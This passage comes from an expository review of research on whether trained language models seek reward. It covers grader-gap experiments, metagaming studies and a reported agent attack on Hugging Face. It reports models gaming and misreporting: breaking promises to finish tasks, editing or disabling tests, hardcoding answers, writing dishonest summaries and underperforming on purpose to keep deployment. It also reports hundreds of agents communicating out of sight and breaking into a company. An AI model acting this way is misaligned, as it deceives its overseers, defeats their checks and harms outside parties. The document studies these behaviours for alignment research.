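They therefore instil a conflict in each copy of the model. One copy trains on documents in which the grader wants comprehensions and users want for-loops. The other trains on documents in which these preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same coding tasks. The formula writes G for the grader, D for the opposing party, f for comprehensions and ¬f for for-loops:

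Grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

The first term is how often the copy that believes the grader favors comprehensions writes them, and the second is the same rate for the copy that believes users want them. If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that writes comprehensions 80% of the time whatever it believes has a gap of zero, so an existing tendency to write them cancels out. A negative gap means that the model follows users rather than the grader.

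The gap is the difference between two parties' influence on a model. It would be zero if neither party influenced the model or if both influenced it equally.

Højmark and colleagues convert each rate p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before averaging across styles and tasks. This gives more weight to changes near 0% or 100%, where a rate has little room to move. A rise from 50% to 59% adds 0.36 to the log-odds, while a rise from 90% to 99% adds 2.40.

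The experiments include several controls:

- Besides comprehensions, the researchers test the choice between single and double quotation marks, and between catching errors and letting the program fail. They treat each of these as a matter of style with no correct answer.
- The opposing party can be users, OpenAI's leadership or the fictional EU law, which a model has little reason to care about. The researchers also set these parties against one another, to check whether a model has simply become more responsive to everybody's wishes.
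- Each belief gets about 4,600 documents, with nearly the same total length for every party.
- The documents describe what each party wants but never show a model acting on it, so the model has no example to imitate.

### Models with known loyalties

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly released OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had been trained to please. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points on comprehensions.

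The results were less clear for the version trained to please users, which on average leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training moved the gap towards users on all four sets. This explanation is plausible, but it suggests that the method is better at detecting a change in a model's loyalty than at establishing which party the model favours overall.

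These were also easy cases, because the three versions had learned by imitating examples whose reasoning openly expressed a wish to please one party. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that this training probably taught surface patterns rather than deep preferences, so the method's success here doesn't guarantee that it can detect what a long run of reinforcement learning produces.

### Breaking a promise for the grader

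Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. They began with coding style, which required 36 fine-tuned models for each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever party the grader was set against. The gaps between the other parties changed much less.

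The growth was uneven across tasks. For short Python tasks, Højmark and colleagues estimated a probability above 99% that the gap had grown, whichever party opposed the grader. For coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the probability was only 17% when users opposed the grader, so that gap had probably shrunk. For a set of agentic programming exercises, the probabilities ranged from 60% to 81%. These probabilities account for the limited number of responses, but not for variation between training runs.

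The next experiment tested honesty. The model has a programming task that it can finish only with a certain file-editing tool. To get access to the tool, it has to promise a supervisor never to use it. It can therefore finish the task only by breaking its promise.

One copy of the model learned, from documents, that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned that the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership demands finishing tasks by any means. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

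| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model loyal to leadership would have done the opposite, breaking its promise more often in the second condition. The late checkpoint went against leadership in both conditions, which in one of them meant acting honestly.

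The late checkpoint's 87% rate of breaking its promise was about the same before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded finishing didn't make it dishonest. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest in general.

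In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that a grader running tests would fail unfinished code, made the promise and broke it. The researchers chose this transcript because it was clear, so it isn't evidence of how often the model reasons this way.

The documents described situations much like this task, which may have made the lesson easy to apply. But in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

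### Other explanations for the rise

The late checkpoint might only have been better at remembering the documents, which it mentioned more often in its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the style analysis using only responses that correctly recalled what one of the parties wanted. The average gap in the grader's favour still grew, but the filter discarded at least 98.9% of the early checkpoint's responses on each of ten task sets, and all of them on several.

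When asked directly, every checkpoint could usually report both parties' preferences. While writing code, however, the models mentioned the grader's preference far more often than the other party's, which they almost never mentioned. In many cases, then, the model may have thought only of the grader's preference, without weighing it against the users'. This still counts as reward-seeking under Højmark and colleagues' definition, but "siding with the grader over users" suggests a deliberate choice that seldom appears in the recorded reasoning.

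A model that has become a better programmer might also associate code more strongly with graders than with users. Højmark and colleagues suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely associated with code, but they haven't run that experiment.

Other limits affect how far the result generalises:

- The evidence for a rise comes from one training run, with four checkpoints for coding style and only two for honesty.
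- Each reported rate comes from a single fine-tuned model. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%, but the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.
- Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. A small gap in a new model could therefore mean that it isn't a reward-seeker, or that the documents didn't influence it.
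- Most of the tasks were short. Models recalled the documents less reliably in more complex settings, which are the ones where reward-seeking would matter most.

The method also can't distinguish terminal reward-seekers from instrumental ones. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one participant argued that only a model seeking reward on the current episode would follow such an obvious hint, because a schemer, or a model seeking influence in deployment, would avoid exposing itself.

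Another participant replied that a model with no safety training has had little reason to hide misbehaviour, and that it might correctly expect nobody to order an expensive retraining because of a toy task. The model's reasoning was also often too convoluted to support any one interpretation. The participant seems right to treat the question as open, because the hint task is evidence against a cautious schemer but not against one that sees no downside to being caught.

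### Models trained to cheat on tests

For a further check, Redwood Research supplied versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, another openly released model, that it had trained by rewarding them for code that passed tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured each model's grader gap on comprehensions, averaged over the three opposing parties.

| Model | Gap before training on the tests | Gap after |
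|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The cheating had nothing to do with comprehensions, and the documents never mentioned cheating. A narrow habit of editing test files wouldn't produce this change, so the training seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general. Redwood's researchers also had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply than Kimi, which fits the difference in the gaps. But an increase in reward-seeking needn't involve a new motive, since the original gpt-oss-120b already had a gap of 33 points.

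### The same reward, a different lesson

Several experiments test whether models learn whatever their graders reward. They keep the reward the same, or make it faultless, and change something else.

In the Anthropic study of cheating, MacDiarmid and colleagues tried inoculation prompting, which meant adding a line to the training prompt that told the model cheating was acceptable. The reward didn't change, and the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Their explanation suggests that the model had learned the same cheats without learning that it was the kind of model that defies its developers.

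A small policy like the one in the maze with red doors shows how a prompt can have this effect. Suppose the probability of cheating is

p = σ(w_habit + w_told·x_told)

where x_told is 1 if the prompt permits cheating and 0 otherwise. Let w_habit start at −3 and w_told at 6. The policy then cheats 5% of the time without permission and 95% of the time with it. Now reward cheating until the policy cheats 99% of the time in training.

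| Training prompt | w_habit after training | Cheating without permission afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention cheating | 4.6 | 99% |
| Permits cheating | −2.2 | 10% |

When the prompt doesn't permit cheating, the whole increase in cheating has to come from the habit weight. When it does, the policy already cheats close to 99% of the time, so the two weights need to rise by only 0.8 each. Both policies receive the same reward for cheating and cheat equally often by the end of training. The weights are made up, and the model leaves out most of what a real network might learn, but it shows why the reward record alone isn't enough to predict what a policy will do later.

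Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper on *Inoculation Prompting*, found a similar effect without any reward signal. They trained a model to imitate Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompt told the model that it always spoke Spanish, it later answered in English but kept the capitals. The prompt already made Spanish answers likely, so training did less to make Spanish the model's default.

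In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) directly tested whether rewarding the right outcomes is enough to prevent cheating. They encouraged a model to cheat on coding problems, discarded every solution that cheated, and trained the model on the remaining honest solutions with the encouragement removed from the prompt. This filtering works like a perfect grader that gives 1 to honest code and 0 to cheating. Yet the model cheated more often after training than before.

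The reasoning that preceded each solution probably explains this. The encouragement had led the model to think about gaming the tests even when it then wrote code that didn't game them. Training reinforced those thoughts along with the code, much as rewarding a correct answer can reinforce unnecessary steps in the reasoning that led to it.

This result complicates the earlier dispute between Turner and Christiano. Christiano expected a grader's mistakes to favour policies that think about reward. In this experiment the labels contained no mistakes, but training still strengthened thoughts about passing tests because the researchers had prompted the model to have them. A better grader removes one source of pressure towards such thoughts, but it can't prevent training from reinforcing them when they accompany good work.

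*Recontextualisation* uses the same effect to reduce cheating. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) generated answers with a prompt that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained the model as though it had given those answers to a prompt that permitted misbehaviour. The model learned to behave well even where misbehaviour was allowed. Models were less likely to learn to write code that only passed faulty tests, or to lie to users, although the flawed training signal stayed the same.

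All these results fit the mathematics of a training update, in which the effect of a given reward depends on what the policy did and what prompted it. They don't show that changing a prompt reliably removes a bad motive. *Conditional Misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) warns that common interventions can hide misbehaviour that returns when particular triggers appear in the context.

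### Turner's test for a reward optimiser

Turner's prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce reward optimisers concerns a narrower kind of system than the reward-seekers Højmark and colleagues measure. A published result would prove him wrong if it showed a trained system that met three conditions at once.

| Condition | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Given a clear choice, the system takes more reward without the task done over the task done without more reward, in over 70% of cases and across varied tasks | The late o3 checkpoint sometimes follows a hint about reward against its instructions | Not shown |
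| This comes from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so | The o3 checkpoints became more responsive to graders during capabilities training | Met for responsiveness to graders, but not for the choice Turner describes |
| The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, rather than only finding an unintended way to complete the task | Claude rewrote its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, and Redwood's models edited their tests | Shown in some models, but not together with the other conditions |

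The 87% rate of broken promises doesn't satisfy the first condition, because breaking the promise also finished the task, so the model never had to choose between the task and the reward. A preference for the grader's coding style doesn't satisfy it either, because the model still writes the program that the user asked for. The hint task comes closer, since following the hint means disobeying the instructions. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, the late checkpoint answered a request for a random odd number with 4, because a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers. Across their targeted tests of reward-seeking, however, the two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in only 39% to 42% of transcripts.

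Whether a model meets the third condition depends on what counts as tampering. Turner counts deceiving the process that assigns reward as tampering, but not finding an unintended solution. When a test suite is the grader, editing its files changes the mechanism that produces the reward, so Redwood's models arguably meet this condition. Hardcoding the expected answers does not change the mechanism. Making a program exit early so that the test software records a success is harder to classify. However, none of these models had to choose between a higher reward and a finished task.

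A direct test would offer a model from ordinary capabilities training that choice on many different tasks, with control over the reward as one of the options. The model would have to believe the offer, and Højmark and colleagues' experience with notes in the prompt suggests this would be hard to arrange.

Turner has also made a second prediction, which would fail only if the first one failed and there was evidence that the reward-seeking didn't come from stories about misbehaving AI. Researchers could provide this evidence by repeating the result with a model that had never read any text about AI, or by reliably removing the influence of such stories. They attempted neither in the experiments with o3.

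## What models say and do about grading in training and in use

Researchers can also study models without running experiments, by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, watching what it does in training and tests, and sampling its conversations with users. These observations cover far more behaviour than experiments can, including the long, difficult tasks where tests of reward-seeking have worked least well. But several motives could usually explain what the model did.

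### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

In 2016 Dario Amodei and his colleagues used the term "reward hacking" for two behaviours. One is pursuing the reward number for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible value. The other is specification gaming, such as hardcoding the answers to a program's tests instead of writing the program.

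Turner separated these meanings in 2025 because people kept asking him whether reward hacking in language models had refuted his 2022 essay. He replied that nearly every observed case was specification gaming, while the essay was about systems that pursue reward itself. He had drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions were wrong before he remembered this distinction. He doesn't deny that specification gaming is common, and he thought Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut more corners than any other released model he had used.

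Turner is right that hardcoding a test doesn't show that a model wants reward, but it doesn't show that the model doesn't want reward either. A model could choose every action for its expected reward and still never touch the reward function, if hardcoding the tests was the easiest way to score. Turner acknowledges that he knows of no experimental data on this kind of reward pursuit, and that nobody knows how to test reliably why an AI took a particular action. One version of his post concludes that language models aren't trying to maximise their reward signals, while another adds "as best we can tell", which is closer to what the evidence supports.

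It can also be hard to tell which of the two behaviours a model has shown. One reader gave the example of a model that was told to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer to return zero. Another suggested tracing the causal chain from the model's work to its reward to find where the model interfered.

| Where the model interferes | Example | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The work | Hardcodes the expected answers | Specification gaming |
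| A measurement of the work | Makes the timer return zero | Disputed |
| The calculation of the reward | Rewrites the reward function | Reward tampering |
| The stored reward | Overwrites the number in memory | Reward tampering |

The reader who suggested this regarded the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, rather than part of the function. Someone who thinks of the whole test program as the grader could reasonably disagree. The chain shows only what a model interfered with, not why. A model might rewrite a reward function because it wants reward, or because the function looks broken and it is trying to help.

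### Whether the difference matters

Some readers accepted Turner's distinction but found it less reassuring than it sounds. One argued that models such as o3 already want something close to reward: to count as having solved the task. He said they find strange new ways to achieve this that training never specifically rewarded, and seem to think that interfering with the tests can count. He didn't expect o3 to take over its reward mechanism if it could. But he thought that if this tendency grew with further training, it would be dangerous for much the same reasons as the pure pursuit of reward.

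Another reader asked what developers should do differently if they knew which kind of model they had. A deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite, so the two kinds might behave identically. One reply was that developers with a true reward optimiser should worry more about securing the reward mechanism and less about the model learning an unrelated goal. Deployed systems might also keep learning from reward, which would give them a signal to overwrite.

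They disagreed about whether training would ever produce such a model. One thought it would be very hard for a model in a modern training system to stumble on a way to overwrite its reward. Another thought a model would quite naturally discover this and come to care about it, as people become addicted to drugs. Much depends on how secure the training system is, because a policy gradient can't reinforce tampering the model never tries.

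### Counting reasoning about graders

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied how often models reason about grading when the task doesn't mention it. They call this *metagaming*, a term from tabletop games for using outside knowledge to decide what to do in the game. Their definition covers reasoning about any feedback or oversight outside the story the task presents.

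Metagaming is broader than *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. A model that follows an instruction only because a monitor might catch it is metagaming, even if it never wonders whether it is in a test. Models can also misjudge how they are graded. For example, a model might recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that it rewards obeying dangerous instructions.

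To count metagaming, the researchers had an automated monitor flag it in the written reasoning of versions of o3 saved during capabilities training. Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported in September 2025 that the released o3 sometimes remarked that a task looked like an alignment test, and that these remarks affected how often it misbehaved. Over the capabilities training, this awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests, although the training included no such tests.

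Metagaming also rose on difficult engineering tasks, where awareness of alignment tests stayed at zero. The model was therefore reasoning more about how its work would be checked, whatever the task, and had not come to think everything was a safety test.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked whether o3 showed more metagaming only because its reasoning had become longer and so mentioned everything more often. They used a task in which the model has to log readings that exceed a required limit, and might falsify them. The share of responses with metagaming rose steadily, while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant.

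In another test, the model answers questions after learning that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above some threshold. The researchers compared this with a version in which they will not deploy it if it scores *below* the threshold. In both versions, the model is told that it is being evaluated. Reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly over training only in the first version, where the model has a reason to do badly on purpose.

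The model's behaviour also changed, and it sometimes searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there. It increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be checking its work. The researchers had to read a great many transcripts to notice this, because a simple search for "grader" or "reward" would have missed these cases, and more of them later in training.

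The model didn't misbehave more as it reasoned more about graders. In a test where it can lie to a safety board about its earlier answers, it increasingly reasoned about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up close to where it began. The rate of successful reward hacking in the training tasks also stayed very low.

One critic objected that the definition of metagaming depends on what the author of a task had in mind. Suppose two people give a model the same coding problem. The first considers the grading part of the task and wants the model to think about it, while the second thinks the model should ignore it. The same reasoning about grading would be metagaming only in the second case. The model has no way of knowing which person wrote the prompt, and trying to work it out would mean thinking about the author, who is also outside the task.

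This criticism of the definition is fair, and it makes any single rate hard to interpret. It does less to weaken the finding that metagaming increased, because the researchers applied the same monitor to each version of the model on the same tasks. Some cases also seem clear under any definition. In one, the model had instructions not to use code for its calculations, and it reasoned about whether a monitor would notice if it did.

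### After safety training, and in ordinary use

Capabilities training ended well before OpenAI released o3. The table compares the last version from that training with the released model on three of the tests.

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | No figure given |
| Underperforming to avoid losing deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
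| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The drop on the log test may mean that safety training worked, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the model might instead have learned to keep its reasoning about graders out of its written text. Under either explanation, we would expect honest logs and little mention of a grader. The explanations differ in what the model would do if it were confident that nobody was checking, which these figures don't measure.

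In ordinary use, metagaming seems to be very rare. OpenAI found it in about 0.01% of sampled staff conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. A monitor flagged possible cases and people then confirmed them, so the figures leave out anything the monitor missed. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because they come from different models and one counts conversations while the other counts replies.

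These rates are far lower than those in the tests, but the tasks also differed. In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers listed settings that had produced almost no metagaming even in the late version of o3, including very simple coding problems and single questions about AI research. But fixing bugs in a large codebase produced a lot of reasoning about hidden tests and how the grader might work, although the task had nothing to do with safety. If most people ask ChatGPT simple questions, metagaming would be rare there even if the model couldn't tell real use from a test.

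The researcher's rule of thumb was to imagine a model that had only seen capabilities tasks scored by their results, and ask when thinking about the scoring would have been useful to it. In one set of about 100 tests, the model received unusual permissions and instructions to use them. It simply followed the instructions in nearly every test. The exception was a request for a realistic phishing email for a staff training course, where the model reasoned at length about what the real test might be.

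### Grader awareness that models don't write down

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't detect thoughts the model doesn't write down, so Anthropic also looks for signs of grader awareness in its models' activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded. Anthropic judged that this had only modest effects on behaviour, but called it a trend worth watching.

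Anthropic also reported preliminary evidence that the model was sometimes aware of a grader without mentioning one. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports this in about 5% of a sample of training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the response referred to grading. In these cases the model couldn't have been repeating something from the prompt, and it was correct about the grader, because training episodes are graded.

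However, this doesn't show that the model was working for the grade. A student can think only about chemistry during an exam while knowing that somebody will mark it. To find out whether the awareness matters, researchers have to vary it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Anthropic did this with its next model, which it released in two versions with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The *System Card* (2026) for these versions reports that the model reasoned about being graded at significant rates, and did not always put this reasoning into words. This grader awareness increased during training, varied among coding environments and was lower in deployment settings. When Anthropic steered the model's activations away from grader awareness, the model communicated differently in coding tasks, so the awareness seems to affect at least how the model writes,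 though it may affect little else.

Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that in the coding environments with the highest risk of grader hacking, about 24% of training episodes contained hidden awareness of being graded and 6% were exploitative. If both figures are shares of all these episodes, the model didn't exploit the grader in about three quarters of the episodes where it was aware of being graded. The 24% isn't directly comparable with the 5% for Opus 4.8, because it covers only these high-risk environments.

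The same blog reports that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time when asked to summarise a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. The rate was 3.7% for Opus 4.8 and 6.0% for Mythos 5, two models that often think about graders. They may care more about honesty, but a model that expected graders to check its summaries for honesty would improve in the same way.

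Outside readers have questioned how reliable these measurements are. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the system card, points out that Opus 4.8 voiced more evaluation awareness than Opus 4.7 and Mythos, the models just before it, while data from Petri, an automated tool for auditing models, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness. It adds that the evaluator models came largely from the same family as the model they evaluated, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Small differences between successive models are therefore weak evidence.

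### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

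METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, though people often describe the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The attack is some of the strongest evidence from outside an experiment that models will go to great lengths to understand a grader. It fits the broad definition of reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues use.

METR's finding is weaker evidence about reward in the narrow sense, because the agents were in an evaluation, where a score need not lead to any change in a model's parameters. An agent can also find out how a scorer works without changing it, and it might want to know in order to do the task properly, cheat on it or simply get a high score. The finding doesn't show that the agents would have chosen a score over finishing the task, as Turner's reward optimiser would.

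The number of agents also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The agents were messaging one another, so a few may have had the idea and persuaded the rest. That would be weaker evidence about the model than 700 isolated agents each deciding to attack. About 500 didn't join, which is hard to explain if every copy of the model would do anything for a score.

### Four readings of a sentence about reward

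Models sometimes write sentences that state a motive outright, such as "to get higher reward, I should do X". Turner lists four things such a sentence could mean. The table compares them with what researchers saw in o3.

| Reading | What it explains | What it doesn't easily explain |
|---|---|---|
| *Loose wording*: "reward" is shorthand for doing well | The late version of o3 used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably | It guessed in detail how a grader might work, and searched for one |
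| *Imitation*: the model learned from its original training text that AIs talk like this | The model had the vocabulary before reinforcement learning began | Talk of evaluation rose when a high score would block deployment, but not when a low score would |
| *A means*: reward helps the model get something else | The released o3 sometimes underperformed, apparently in part to avoid losing deployment or capabilities | In one transcript, the late version wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation" |
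| *An end*: the model values reward for itself | That same remark about the grade | The underperformance, unless the model thought that the test rewarded it |

A model could talk about reward for more than one reason, and training could turn one reason into another. The model might first mention reward because it has read about AIs that do. If its answer then scores well, training also makes such remarks more likely, whether or not the remark helped. Talk of reward could therefore become a verbal habit. If thinking about the grader did lead to better scores, it could also start to guide the model's choices.

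Another reading, not on Turner's list, is that a model may think about what the grader wants in order to work out what the question means, as people often do with an exam question they don't understand. One of o3's transcripts looks much like this. The model had to answer yes or no to whether a piece of text was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior", and it spent a long time trying to work out who had written the question and what they would count as correct. The critic of metagaming had struggled with the question in the same way, because it is ambiguous and the correct answer depends on what its author meant.

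A model may clearly state a motive that didn't cause its behaviour. When the late version of o3 underperformed on purpose, it sometimes reasoned that the test was meant to check whether it was clever enough to do so, and that a low score would demonstrate its cunning. The researchers varied the scenario to see whether this reasoning caused the underperformance, but the results weren't clear. One of them said that reducing a long reasoning trace to a single story was like reading tea leaves.

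Researchers can tell the readings apart only by changing something that matters under one and not under another. For example, if a model uses "reward" only to mean doing well, a new belief about the grader's taste in coding style shouldn't affect how it writes code. In the experiments that gave two copies of o3 opposite beliefs about this, the beliefs did affect the code, which is evidence that loose wording isn't the full explanation. The experiments couldn't distinguish seeking reward as a means from seeking it as an end.

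### Do models behave differently when they expect a grade?

The critic of metagaming was also puzzled that models that cheat so much in tests behave so well in ordinary work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated so often on METR's tasks that METR couldn't give it a meaningful score. Yet the critic used it almost every day for programming and couldn't recall it cheating. A model that looked for a grader to satisfy in every conversation would be nearly useless, because it would waste most of its effort on graders that didn't exist.

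The critic hypothesises that these models pursue a score when a task looks like a graded episode, such as a benchmark or a training exercise, and otherwise mostly do what the user means. This fits the rarity of metagaming in ordinary use and Anthropic's finding that grader awareness is lower in deployment settings.

The critic also had some informal evidence. When Claude models received a score after each attempt at a task, they focused too narrowly on the score and raised it in ways that missed its purpose. When the critic instead gave them the scoring criteria as a description of what was wanted, without any scores, the results were much closer to what was intended. It would be easy to test this systematically.

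A model can also pick up bad habits in training without pursuing any goal. The critic distinguishes *reflexes*, which stay the same whatever the model learns about its situation, from *flexible pursuit*, which adapts. For example, Fable 5 uses stock phrases that many users dislike. You can convince it that they annoy you, and it can explain exactly why, but it keeps using them. A model trying to please you, or to please a judge that cared whether you were pleased, should stop. The agents that attacked Hugging Face can't have been relying on a reflex like this, because breaking into an unfamiliar system requires changing plans when something fails.

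One of the researchers behind the metagaming study thought that the critic relied too much on personal experience. Other heavy users report that models regularly cheat in everyday coding. The critic accepted that this was plausible and that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but said that how often users see cheating depends on how they use the models.

Another possibility is that supervision matters more than grading. In most training and testing, a model works alone for a long time, while ordinary users check in every few minutes. One programmer told a model to keep working until several hundred tests passed, and came back hours later to a message reporting success. The model had disabled 15 of the tests as impossible and hardcoded the answers to ten others. The task was scored, long and unsupervised, so it fits both explanations.

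An experiment could test whether cheating depends on the prospect of a grade or on a lack of supervision by giving a model the same work under four conditions, with or without a visible score and with or without frequent check-ins from a user. If the grade matters, the model should cheat more when it can see a score, even with frequent check-ins. If supervision matters, it should cheat more without frequent check-ins, even when there is no score.

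## How loose wording enters arguments about advanced AI

The names programmers give to parts of a program can mislead people about what it does, even though they make no difference to the computer. Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that AI researchers named their programs after what they hoped the programs would do. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes him as saying that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question", and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something. A name that described the mechanism, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER, would also work, and people could then argue about whether finding intersections in a network amounts to understanding.

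In a summary of the essay, Ireson-Paine notes that McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed. McDermott also granted that most people in AI knew the pitfalls and did good work anyway.

Turner applied the complaint to alignment research. His list of misleading terms includes much of the basic vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The table shows some of these terms and what each refers to in training.

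| Term | What it can suggest | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Something the policy finds attractive | A number that scales an update |
| Agent | Something with a will of its own | Whatever the designers trained with reinforcement learning |
| Objective | What the system is trying to do | The score that the learning algorithm pushes up or down |
| Incentivised | The system has a motive | Training would strengthen the behaviour if it occurred |
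| Expected reward | What the system anticipates | An average over many episodes |
| Discount factor | How impatient the system is | How much later rewards count towards the return |
| Optimal | Where training ends up | No available policy scores higher in the stated environment |

For example, the two-line lookup table for leaving the building was optimal with a discount factor of 0.5, but the table has no preference for earlier reward.

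McDermott's test also works on the word "reward". "A system trained with reward will try to get reward" sounds almost true by definition, but with "G0034" in place of "reward", it sounds like a claim that needs evidence.

### "Trained to maximise reward"

Sutton and Barto's textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning "how to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". This is a good description of the problem a learning algorithm is designed to solve. But "so as to" can also describe a motive, and a reader who takes it that way will think every trained policy wants reward. Turner says he still believed this after completing a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning.

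In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that reinforcement-learning methods typically involve "creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal", and concluded that such systems have an inherent tendency to take over their own reward as they become more intelligent. That conclusion depends on the system optimising for reward, but the use of reinforcement learning shows only that the system was optimised for it.

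Turner has accused others of the same mistake, including Yudkowsky in his "List of Lethalities", but the text mostly doesn't support the accusation. In item 16 of *AGI Ruin*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's edition of the list, Yudkowsky writes that training on even a very simple loss function (a score that training pushes down) "doesn't produce inner optimization in that direction". In item 18, he does warn that a powerful AI strongly optimising its reward signal would kill people, but he introduces this as a hypothetical case, with the words "even if it ends up perfectly inner-aligned on that reward signal".

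Turner has a better case against item 19, where Yudkowsky writes that current methods, if they work at all, can align a system only to "known direct functions of sense data and reward functions". Turner replies that nobody knows how to make a trained system care about its sense data or its reward either. This seems right for policy gradients, because an update strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action, and that could be a response to red things rather than to reward. Still, Yudkowsky's mistake here is about which goals are easy to instil, and he doesn't claim that trained systems pursue reward by definition.

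Turner's evidence about Bengio comes from a conversation after a talk, so readers can't check it, but Bengio and his co-authors use similar wording in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They describe reinforcement learning as a method where "the AI is trained to maximize its expectation of discounted future rewards". The word "its" is misleading for a policy gradient, where the expectation is an average that the policy never has to calculate. They also define a policy as the strategy an agent uses "to achieve its goals or maximize its rewards", which makes it easy to treat goals and rewards as the same thing. The paper later lists reward maximisation as one of two main ways dangerous misalignment could emerge, which may be a real danger but doesn't follow from the definition.

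An argument can reach the same conclusion without relying on the definition. In their article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter make a claim about "any reinforcement learning agent that can intervene in its own feedback". They say the claim depends on a handful of assumptions, which their paper sets out. A reader who remembers "any" but forgets the assumptions will be left with Bostrom's version.

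*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) criticises what it calls the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption", the related belief that a trained model will satisfy its training objective. The paper identifies three sources of error: the network may be unable to represent the best policy, the training data may be too limited to identify it, and the learning algorithm may fail to find it. These are good reasons to doubt that a model is optimal for its training objective, but they don't show what the model pursues. A lookup table could be free of all three errors without pursuing anything, and a policy with many errors could still be trying, clumsily, to get reward.

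It would be correct to say that reinforcement learning tends to produce policies that score well, and that some of them may come to pursue the score. The stronger claim, that the system does pursue the score, is true of AIXI and planners like it.

### From optimal policies to trained ones

The power-seeking theorems are about optimal policies, but people often cite them when discussing something else. For example, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, another version of the paper on proxy rewards by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, warns that "optimizing a learned proxy reward can be dangerous" and might encourage power-seeking. It cites the theorem of Turner and colleagues in support.

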